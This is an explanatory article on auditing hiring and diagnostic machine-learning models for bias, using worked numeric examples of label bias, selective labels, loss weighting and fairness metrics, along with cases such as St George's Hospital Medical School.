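# Auditing training data and objectives for bias in hiring and diagnostic AI

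## What does an audit of training data and objectives examine?

An audit of training data and objectives examines the records a machine-learning model learned from and the goal its developers set for it. A model that learns from past decisions can repeat the faults in them. It can also meet its developers' goal exactly and still treat people badly. The auditor may work for the developer, a firm the developer hired, or a regulator.

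Two examples are a model that ranks job applicants to help a recruiter decide whom to interview, and one that estimates how likely a chest X-ray is to show disease. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025) reports that job postings attract more than 100 candidates on average, which explains the demand for the first. The second comes as radiologists are scarce. Both are built with supervised learning, in which developers collect past cases with known answers and train the model until its outputs come close to those answers.

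### From past cases to a decision

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) identifies the points at which bias enters this process, and *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) summarizes them for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Bias can enter when somebody defines a "good" employee in measurable terms. The past examples may carry prejudice or leave some groups out. The recorded details may be too coarse to separate strong candidates from weak ones in some groups. A detail that predicts performance may also track race or sex. An employer may even choose such details deliberately to hide discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst call masking, but they thought the accidental kinds of bias were more common and easier to overlook.

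To build a hiring model, the vendor or employer first chooses past cases to train it on, such as the company's own staff or a pool from several companies. If the company has hired few older people, the model will mostly learn the traits of successful younger ones. The vendor or employer then chooses the features, which are the details about each person that the model receives. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 18 vendors of hiring assessments, whose features came mostly from questionnaires, video interviews and games. Many employers also rely on the reputation of a candidate's university, which is free to look up but, as Barocas and Selbst point out, may indicate little about job skills. This makes assessments less accurate for groups whose members attend highly regarded universities less often.

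An employer wants to hire people who will be good at the job. That quality is a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly. Somebody therefore picks a target, a measurable quantity for the model to predict instead, such as sales revenue or an annual review score. The target is a proxy for the construct, which means it stands in for it, much as a postcode can stand in for race. The label is the target's recorded value for one person, such as the 4 out of 5 that a manager chose to give an employee last year. After training, the model produces a score for each new applicant. The recruiter sets a threshold, perhaps the top twenty scores, and decides whether applicants on either side of it get an interview, a rejection or a second look. Those actions then become data. Fabris and colleagues note that a dismissal shortens an employee's tenure, and tenure is a key target for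 the models that screen later applicants.

Building the X-ray model involves the same steps, but the choices are less obvious. For *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues gathered 224,316 chest images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. They chose 14 observations to label, based on how often each appeared in reports and its clinical importance. They included pneumonia even though it is a clinical diagnosis that an image can only suggest. The model received only the images, without symptoms or history. When a patient had several views, the model output the highest probability among them, which makes flagging more likely.

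The training labels came from the radiologists' reports, not from a new reading of the images. A rule-based program searched the report summaries for phrases and marked each observation positive, negative or uncertain. It marked "may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema" as uncertain, for example. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8% of studies were uncertain and only 6.8% positive. Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of handling uncertain labels in training, including ignoring them, counting them all as negative and counting them all as positive. They compared the results by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Counting uncertain labels as positive did better than counting them as negative for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (0.858 against 0.811),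 but worse for consolidation (0.899 against 0.932). With only 200 validation studies, the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence for either rule, but the choice of rule does change the model.

The rule also changes who counts as healthy. Irvin and colleagues labeled a patient "no finding" only if the report listed no disease as positive or uncertain. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the same images, along with others, but applied the label to any patient whose report listed no disease as positive. A patient whose report mentions only a possible pneumonia therefore counts as healthy in the second study but not in the first.

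Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues then set one threshold for all patients, the one with the highest F1 score. F1 balances the share of flagged cases that are correct against the share of true cases that the model flags, but it doesn't account for the harm of missing an illness. They had triage in mind, where a patient whom the model labels healthy waits longer for a doctor. The threshold also affects how many alerts staff must handle. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients. Staff who get that many alerts may start to ignore them.

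### What training minimises

Training searches for the model *f* that makes a weighted average of errors over the past cases as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* denotes the features of case *i*, *y* its label and *w* its weight. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score departs from the label. The label, loss and weight each fix a value judgement. The label defines the right answer, the loss determines how much worse a large error is than a small one, and the weight determines whose errors, or which kinds of error, matter more. The objective consists of the target, the penalties and any constraints that developers add.

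The usual loss for yes-or-no targets is cross-entropy. If a patient is ill and the model gives a probability *p* of illness, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. *CheXNet* (2017), a pneumonia detector, weights the loss on each pneumonia case by the share of training images without pneumonia, and the loss on every other case by the share with it. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) puts the weight on pneumonia cases at about 0.99, so an error on one of them counts roughly 99 times as much as an equal error on a patient without pneumonia.

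There is a good technical reason for this, since a model that always answered "no pneumonia" would otherwise be right nearly every time. But the weights also change what a score means. For patients whose true chance of pneumonia is *p*, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

$$s = \frac{w_+\,p}{w_+\,p + w_-\,(1-p)}$$

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, a patient with a 1% chance of pneumonia gets a score of 0.5. A doctor who read that score as a probability would overestimate the risk fiftyfold. The ratio of 99 to 1 comes from counting images, not from a clinician's judgment of how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a needless follow-up. If 10% of the training images had shown pneumonia, the same formula would have set the ratio at 9 to 1, even though missing a case would have been just as bad for the patient.

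Weighting every case equally is also a choice. If nine in ten past cases come from one group, a given improvement on that group lowers the average loss nine times as much as the same improvement on everyone else. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how warning signs specific to small groups can end up as statistical noise. Developers can counter this by changing the objective. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho added a term to the loss that multiplies the squared gap between two groups' average predictions by a chosen number. A positive number pushes the averages together, while a negative one rewards the gap. They used both to produce a wide range of models for testing auditing methods.

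### The rates an auditor computes

Auditors compare results between groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In employment, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other laws cover age and disability. Suppose a hiring model has screened 100 applicants from each of two groups and, unrealistically, that someone knows who would have done the job well.

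| | Suitable, shortlisted | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, shortlisted | Unsuitable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 50% for A and 20% for B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.4. The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the model rejects, which is 10 of 50 in A (20%) and 16 of 32 in B (50%). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the model shortlists, which is 20% in A and about 6% in B.

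A model's scores are calibrated if, among people given a score of 0.8, about 80% turn out to be suitable, and likewise for every other score. Suppose this model gave 0.8 to everyone on the shortlist and 0.2 to everyone else. On the shortlist, 40 of the 50 people in group A and 16 of the 20 in group B are suitable, which is 80% of each group. Among those rejected, 20% of each group are suitable. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a suitable applicant from group B is still two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one from group A. Measures of fairness can conflict in this way, and choosing between them requires a separate judgement.

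In medical audits, a missed illness can count as a false positive or a false negative, depending on what the model predicts. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' model predicts "no finding", so calling an ill patient healthy is a false positive. If a model predicts pneumonia instead, missing the disease is a false negative. The researchers avoid this confusion by using the term "underdiagnosis rate" for the share of ill people whom a model declares healthy.

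In real data, the "suitable" and "ill" columns come from labels. If the labels are wrong more often for one group (label bias), or exist only for people selected by an earlier decision (selective labels), the error rates calculated from them are flawed too.

### Three questions in one word

People who call a model biased may mean that its training data describes people inaccurately, that its training target doesn't match the system's purpose, or that the resulting decisions are unacceptable. Each complaint needs different evidence.

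If an employer rates disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better, those ratings are false, but training will treat them as correct. Even records of physical facts can contain errors that differ between groups. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. A model trained on those heights would have an error that depends on sex.

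Accurate records can also measure the wrong thing. Health models often use medical spending as a proxy for need. Poorer patients spend less at the same level of illness, so the model underestimates how ill they are even though every bill is correct. Zhao and colleagues classify this as "value misalignment".

The third complaint can apply even when the records are accurate and the target is appropriate. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. The distances were presumably correct, and employers do want lower turnover. But US housing is racially segregated, so distance can correlate with race. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv left it out while other companies kept using it, a disagreement that better data would not have settled.

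Jacobs and Wallach similarly distinguish disputes about measurement from disputes about values. They worry that people argue about values in mathematical terms, which makes it hard for those affected by a system to take part. Barocas (2019) is more hopeful, arguing in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that stating a problem formally can reveal the beliefs and goals behind it. They can both be right, since an explicit target gives people something to object to if they are able to see it.

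A hiring or diagnostic model is misaligned with human values when it meets its training objective but fails to serve its purpose. Liu and colleagues observe that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve people's health or job prospects even when they predict well on their training data. The purpose, however, differs from one party to another. An employer may want staff who stay, while an applicant wants to be judged on whether they can do the work. A hospital has to ration beds and staff, an insurer has to hold down costs, and the patient wants the illness found. A model that predicts spending well may suit the insurer and fail the patient, so an auditor who reports misalignment has to name the party whose purpose the system fails.

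### What each level of access allows

How many of the three questions a reviewer can address depends on what the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors submit inputs and see outputs; grey-box access, to some of the model's internal workings; white-box access, to all of them; and outside-the-box access, to training data, code, methods and documents. Under this scheme, an auditor with white-box access alone still cannot evaluate the training data or methods, so outside-the-box access matters more for these three questions.

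With full access, a reviewer can compare labels with the original reports or performance files, read the loss function and its weights, and retrain the model on another target to see who moves up or down the ranking. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an objective behind Facebook's news feed that, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. The company detected the problem only in 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An earlier audit might have made the company justify that weight. In hiring, Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes a review of the assessment company Pymetrics in which Northeastern University researchers examined documents, data, source code and seven models, though such materials cannot establish what a good employee is.

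A reviewer with the data alone can see which groups the records cover, how the labels came about and whether they differ between groups, and which features correlate with a protected attribute. The data are not enough to predict what the finished model will do because, as Cen and Alur explain, the same data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on choices the data do not show. Unless the developer also discloses the objective, the reviewer may have to guess which column the model was trained to predict.

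An auditor can learn much about whether a model's decisions are acceptable from its outputs alone. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats the task as a statistical test in which the auditor queries the model on a chosen pool of cases and decides whether the gap between groups stays within a tolerance. Someone still has to choose the pool and the tolerance, and measuring a gap in error rates requires labels the auditor trusts. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model's internals would help, using 1,650 small classifiers and between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Enlarging the neural network that analysed the classifiers' answers cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and with the larger networks, extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because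 the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. The classifiers had five inputs and used synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool.

An auditor cannot determine the cause of a bias from a model's outputs alone. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works through a case in which every label is correct. Suppose women do more public service than men, public service matters for the outcome, and the model has no feature for it. Other features that differ between men and women then act as proxies for the missing one, and an application's score shifts when an auditor changes the signs of gender in it. In the outputs, this can look just like the effect of training on prejudiced ratings.

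Some audits have been more limited. The video-interview company HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which examined only the documentation of a single assessment and concluded that the assessment met a legal standard for non-discrimination. ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or test its models. According to Brookings, HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release.

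## Why can a model trained on biased records pass an accuracy test?

Developers usually test a model on past cases that they held back from training. Those cases come from the same hospital or employer as the training data, so their labels usually have the same faults. If the model has learned those faults, the test counts each mistake it copies as a correct answer. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) points out that even a "perfect" model, with no error on a biased dataset, would still carry the dataset's bias.

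The sum is easy if clinicians never record an illness that a patient doesn't have. If a share *r* of a group is ill, and clinicians record a true illness with probability *d*, then

$$\text{recorded rate} = d \times r$$

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 people who are ill. Clinicians record 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
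| Ill | 200 | 200 |
| Ill according to the records | 180 | 120 |
| Errors of a model that copies the records, judged by the records | 0 | 0 |
| Ill people that this model misses | 20 | 80 |

A model that matches the records perfectly shows no error in either group, yet it misses 20 ill people in group A and 80 in group B, for underdiagnosis rates of 10% and 40%.

A model that correctly identified all 200 ill people in each group would score lower on this test than one that copies the records. Twenty of its correct findings in group A and 80 in group B would look like false alarms, because the records don't list those people as ill. Its measured accuracy would be 98% in group A and 92% in group B, while the model that copies the records would score 100% in both. A reviewer might even conclude that the better model is biased against group B.

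In practice, models can't tell which individual illnesses went unrecorded, so they estimate probabilities. If clinicians' omissions within a group have nothing to do with a patient's features, and the model can tell the groups apart, training pushes the score towards

$$s_g(x) = d_g \, r_g(x)$$

where the last term is the true chance of illness for a patient in group *g* with features *x*. Someone with a 50% chance of illness gets a score of 0.45 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and a threshold of 0.4 flags only the patient in group A. Both scores are calibrated against the records. In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor likewise stayed calibrated to the biased label while drifting further from the true one as the bias grew.

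Running fairness checks on the held-back cases doesn't solve the problem. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model to predict performance reviews from résumés, then runs the standard fairness checks. If managers rate some groups too low, the checks will be biased too, and the model can pass them.

Random label errors have the opposite effect. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, explain that a model may still learn the right rule from them but will look worse than it is, because some of its correct answers don't match the wrong labels. A good test score or a gap between groups is weak evidence until someone has checked the labels.

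### Records that cover only the people hired

The hospital in this example at least has a record for every patient. An employer learns how well people do a job only if it hires them, so its data have selective labels. Comparing how the hired people from each group perform can suggest bias where there is none, or miss bias that exists. The reasoning behind this check is that if hired women do better than hired men, the employer may have demanded more of women.

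Imagine that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and that the employer can judge each person's chance of doing the job well.

| Chance of doing well | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 0 |
| 75% | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 30 | 40 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 |

An employer who hires every applicant with at least a 50% chance of doing well in the job hires 80 people from group A and 60 from group B. On average, 60 of the 80 do well (75%), as do 39 of the 60 (65%). Both groups faced the same standard, but the higher success rate in group A makes it look as if its members faced a stricter one.

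If the employer now requires a 70% chance of doing well from group B only, it hires 20 people from that group, and 15 of them do well. The success rate is 75% in both groups, which looks fair, but the employer has turned away 40 people from group B who were just as promising as 30 it hired from group A.

The average over everyone hired depends on how far above the hiring bar people are, but only the weakest people hired show where that bar is. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, and *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) explains it with a similar hiring example. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that it could make comparisons of success rates misleading in a dataset of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

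*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a stricter check. It infers discrimination against a group only if decision-makers select its members less often and those selected succeed more often. Gaebler and Goel prove that this inference is correct if one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of success increases. The example above meets that condition. The test correctly finds no discrimination when there is one bar, but it misses the double standard because the success rates are equal. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police searches, but they didn't check hiring.

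What a model learns from such data depends on its target. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, compare three choices. In the hiring example, a model that could see only an applicant's group would learn these figures:

| Target | Group A | Group B, same bar | Group B, stricter bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well, using hired people only | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| Gets hired | 80% | 60% | 20% |
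| Gets hired and does well, using all applicants | 60% | 39% | 15% |

If a model is trained to predict the employer's own decisions, as is common in hiring, it reproduces the employer's bias against group B. The same happens if the developer counts every rejected applicant as a failure. But if the model learns only from how hired people perform, a stricter hiring standard for group B raises the model's estimates for that group, because only its strongest applicants were hired. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove it for decision-makers who use information missing from the data, such as an impression from an interview, and reproduce it in simulations based on New York police stops.

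The proof is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that the outcome is measured fairly. If the manager who set the higher bar also underrates the people who clear it, the two biases push the model in opposite directions, and the data don't show which is larger. The list of applicants may also be skewed. Fawkes and colleagues note that a firm where women know not to apply can look fair when a reviewer compares its hires with its applicants.

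### Telling the faults apart

A gap between groups can also arise because the data include too few people from one group, or because the features measure one group less well. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only some of these problems.

| Fault | Signature in the data | Remedy | Do more records of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Often none, if the test labels share it | Better labels, or a correction based on known error rates | No |
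| Selective labels | No outcomes for people whom an earlier decision turned away | Outcomes for some of those people, or evidence about people near the bar | No |
| Under-representation | Few cases from a group, and errors that fall as developers add more | More cases from that group | Yes |
| Features that measure one group worse | Higher error in that group, even with plenty of its data | Better or additional measurements | Only up to a point |

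Petersen and colleagues split a model's expected error into three parts: the distance between its average prediction and the best possible one, how much its predictions vary with the sample of training data, and the error that even the best possible model would make with the same features. Adding cases from a small group can reduce the first two but not the last. They cite a chest X-ray study in which models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases. This may be because breast tissue partly obscures the chest in these images. More X-rays of women would not remove that obstacle, though a different measurement might.

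Adding more records doesn't change *d* either. With ten times as many patients, the records in the medical example would list 1,800 ill people in group A and 1,200 in group B. The estimated rates would be more precise but still wrong by the same amount.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) simulated training on faulty records in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. In one simulation, 40% of true outcomes were missing from the records. With 60,000 cases, a model trained on the records predicted the true outcome correctly 51% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes. Across the error rates they tried, models trained on the faulty records had stopped improving by 50,000 cases.

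More data may even do harm. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. In one, a model predicting who earns more than $50,000 correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap rose to 21 points when the researchers removed every woman from the training data. It rose by the same amount when they instead kept the women but relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners.

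With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases than including it did. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so a safer conclusion is that adding badly labelled cases often fails to help. The researchers also treated the original labels as correct, so any label bias already in the data remained in their tests.

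Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises under-representation. Evidence from Petersen and colleagues suggests that the effect of under-representation depends on how much the groups differ. Representation mattered in a study they cite on chest X-rays, which differ a lot between men and women. It mattered less in their own work on brain scans, which are more alike.

### Why deleting the protected attribute often fails

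A developer might delete the patient's group from the model's inputs so that it cannot learn a separate recording rate for each. This works only if the other features don't reveal the group. Jones and Glocker write the model's estimate as a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here *y* is the recorded label, *a* is the group, and the weight *p(a | x)* is the probability of each group given the features. If the features identify the group, one weight is close to 1 and the model again has a separate rule for each group. The patient with a 50% chance of illness still gets 0.45 or 0.30, depending on the group. If the features carry no information about the group, that patient gets 0.375 in either group, which removes the gap but leaves everyone's score too low.

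Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to identify groups from medical images. In chest X-rays, the classifiers distinguished men from women with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and white from non-white patients with about 0.94. In photographs of the retina, the AUROC for sex was only 0.64. When the researchers corrupted one group's disease labels, accuracy fell significantly only in datasets where the group was easy to identify. Similarly, Ceccon and colleagues found that the four cases in which other features best predicted the protected attribute also had the largest gaps under the heaviest label bias.

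Removing the revealing features as well can weaken the effect, but the model will then score lower on a test that uses the old labels, even if it has improved. Jones and Glocker prove that if test cases come from the same distribution as training cases, removing group information that the model would otherwise have used must reduce its predictive power.

Developers also need information that the records lack to decide which features to drop. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a feature does harm if, given the other features, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. In the paper's example, if two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding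 neighbourhood to the model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime. To apply the rule, a developer has to know how neighbourhood relates to actual offending, and arrest data don't contain that information.

There are also reasons to keep the attribute. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues describe a dispute in medicine. Some people argue that including race makes decisions more accurate for all groups, while others argue that it entrenches harmful ideas about race. Either way, an auditor needs the attribute to compare groups and correct for different recording rates.

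### What the records cannot settle

Group B's recorded rate of 12% is consistent with many combinations of true illness rate and share of illnesses recorded. Clinicians may have recorded every illness in a group where 12% are ill, 80% of illnesses where 15% are ill, or 60% where 20% are ill. No analysis of the records alone can distinguish these cases, because they contain only the product of *d* and *r*. Jones and Glocker make the general point that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well, and that the same model may be appropriate under one and inappropriate under another.

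The value of *d*, the share of ill patients whose illness was recorded, has to come from outside the records. If a survey using a reliable test finds that 20% of group B is ill, and 12% has a recorded diagnosis, then *d* is 0.12 divided by 0.20, or 0.6. An auditor could also take a sample of patients with illness confirmed by biopsy and count how many had a recorded diagnosis. Guerdan and colleagues call such knowledge an anchor. If the records can also contain diagnoses of healthy people, the auditor needs two suitable anchors to find the two unknown error rates, such as the true rate of illness and a type of patient who is certain to be healthy.

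A developer who knows *d* can correct the training. The correction that Guerdan and colleagues build on replaces the loss ℓ with an adjusted one. Where records contain no false illnesses, the adjusted penalty for a recorded illness is

$$\tilde{\ell}(f, 1) = \frac{\ell(f, 1) - (1-d)\,\ell(f, 0)}{d}$$

and the penalty for everyone else stays the same. With *d* at 0.6, the 120 recorded cases in group B count as 200 ill patients and minus 80 healthy ones. The minus 80 cancels out, on average, the 80 ill patients whom the records list as healthy. In the simulation with 40% of outcomes missing, a correction of this kind, combined with reweighting for selection, raised accuracy from 51% to 74% when the researchers supplied the true error rates. It reached 69% when they estimated the rates from the data.

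The method's main weakness is that its anchor assumption can be wrong. Guerdan and colleagues also tested it on health and employment data with known errors added. When they assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome, the corrected estimates were poor because nobody's risk was that high. In the health data, the highest risk was about 85%. They could discover this only because they had the true outcomes, which an auditor usually lacks.

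Error rates can also vary within a group. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of patients whose decision to see a doctor depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. If mild cases go unrecorded more often, a single correction for the whole group will leave scores too low for mild cases and push them too high for severe ones. Treatment can change error rates too. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed data behind an algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for need. They found that this proxy wrongly classified 64% of low-need patients inside a care programme as high-need, compared with 37% outside it.

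Good documentation can help an auditor find weak labels. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation state who chose the labels, how they were produced and which are at high risk of bias. But *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) says there is still an unmet need for ways to correct label bias when the true labels are unknown.

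When outcomes are recorded only for people who were selected (selective labels), the useful outside evidence concerns people near the selection threshold. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used data in which applicants were assigned to screeners at random. Lenient and strict screeners therefore saw similar applicants, and the additional applicants whom lenient screeners passed show what would happen if the threshold were slightly lower. However, the outcome in that study was whether the person was later hired, which is another human judgement. Evaluators in other fields face the same difficulty because, as D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, their data come from the decision system they hope to improve.

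### How large a fault would change the result?

An auditor who has no trusted data to check the records against can use sensitivity analysis to work out how inaccurate the records would have to be to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives these limits for records that leave out true cases.

Say that a model flags 200 patients in group B, made up of 100 of the 120 with a recorded illness and 100 others. It seems to miss 20 of 120 ill people, or 17%. If another 80 people are ill but unrecorded, the true underdiagnosis rate depends on how many of them the model flagged:

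$$\frac{20}{200} \;\le\; \text{true underdiagnosis rate} \;\le\; \frac{20 + 80}{200}$$

The true miss rate is 10% if the model flagged all 80 unrecorded cases and 50% if it flagged none. It is higher than the measured 17% whenever the model finds a smaller share of the unrecorded cases than of the recorded ones. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied unrecorded crime, think this is more likely than the reverse. It seems likely in medicine too, because the model learned what illness looks like from the recorded cases.

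Fawkes and colleagues extended the method to several faults at once. Their software takes an assumed amount of error and searches for the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure that would fit the data. The faults they covered were wrong labels, people missing from the data, and an organisation's other policies that affect the outcome. For example, a bank's interest rate influences whether borrowers repay. All 14 standard datasets they examined had at least one of these faults.

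In one dataset, with 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. This is the worst case, where the errors fall where they do the most damage. Still, an auditor who reports a small gap needs some reason to think the errors don't fall that way.

Comparisons of selection rates held up best in these tests because they don't use outcome labels. For the same reason, they can't show whether the people rejected were suitable. Adding assumptions narrows the range of possible results, but a false assumption makes the narrower range misleading, so Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few assumptions as possible.

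Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test that doesn't need the true outcome. It checks whether a model predicts acceptable proxies for the construct, such as a student's grades, better than it predicts something it should not, such as race or gender. In an admissions example, the test established that the model predicted the proxies better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race, a result Coston treats as inconclusive. The test could catch a hiring model that mainly detects an applicant's sex, but not the model that copies the medical records. That model predicts the recorded illnesses perfectly and the patient's group poorly, so it would pass while missing 80 ill people in group B.

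## How does a reviewer check hiring records for past discrimination?

The label on a rejected application records the outcome but not the reason. To find out whether discrimination contributed, a reviewer can trace each application through the hiring process, compare similarly qualified applicants, look for details that reveal a protected attribute, and alter one detail to see whether the score changes. None of these checks is conclusive, so reviewers also need evidence from outside the employer's records.

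### Reconstructing the path of each application

The reviewer asks for every application, including those that no person read, with the date and stage of each decision, the stated reason, and the recruiter or software version responsible. A list of the people hired and rejected would leave out most of these decisions. In *Help Wanted*, Rieke and Bogen (2018) describe hiring as a series of small decisions and report that software rarely makes the final choice to hire but often rejects people automatically, many of them early in the process.

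Suppose the records look like this:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Pass rate in B divided by pass rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Passed an automated filter | 600 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Got an interview | 180 | 108 | 0.90 |
| Got the job | 45 | 27 | 1.00 |

The impact ratio for the whole process is 27/45, or 0.6, which is also the product of the three ratios in the last column. A reviewer who saw only the interview records would find that a quarter of each group got the job and might conclude that the process was fair, even though most of the gap arose at the filter.

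The reviewer also checks pass rates for each recruiter, because two recruiters with opposite preferences can cancel out in the total. Dates need checking as well, because once a company starts using a screening tool, its records contain the tool's decisions as well as people's. A new model trained on those records partly copies the old tool.

This check can show where a gap opens but not why. It also misses people who never applied. Rieke and Bogen point out that advertising systems and job boards show openings to some people and not others, and an employer's files don't record this.

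### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case concerns student admissions, but the task was the same as in hiring. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a program that a staff member at a London medical school wrote to choose applicants for interview. The program was meant to save work and make decisions more consistent. It was based on an analysis of how the selection panel made its choices, and by 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

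The application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. The program's decisions correlated highly with the staff's, which must have looked like success despite this bias. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected what the staff were already doing.

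Two lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the Race Relations Act, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), in the official record of Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

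Other details rest on one participant's memory. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls an exchange in November 1986 with William Evans, an administrator who was entering applications. Collier asked him to enter an applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the applicant would have been interviewed with the first score and rejected with the second. Because Collier changed race and sex together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the 18-point difference, although Evans told him that race counted for much more.

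Collier also writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong, and that Evans raised concerns internally in 1984. The commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did failed to report the bias.

About 12% of the school's students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. This higher share is weak evidence of fair admissions, because nobody could calculate the share among applicants. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form.

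### Comparing similarly qualified applicants

Employers may object that unequal hiring rates reflect unequal qualifications. To test this, a reviewer sorts applicants by the qualifications the job requires and compares selection rates within each category.

| Qualifications | Group A applicants | Selected from A | Group B applicants | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 | 12 (40%) |
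| Weaker | 40 | 4 (10%) | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 34 | 100 | 19 |

If the employer had selected people from group B at the rates it used for equally qualified people from group A, it would have chosen 15 of the 30 strong applicants and 7 of the 70 weaker ones, or 22 in all. The gap of 15 people then splits into two parts:

$$34 - 19 = \underbrace{(34 - 22)}_{\text{different qualifications}} + \underbrace{(22 - 19)}_{\text{different treatment}} = 12 + 3$$

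In this example, the objection explains most of the gap, but the employer still turned down strong applicants from group B more often.

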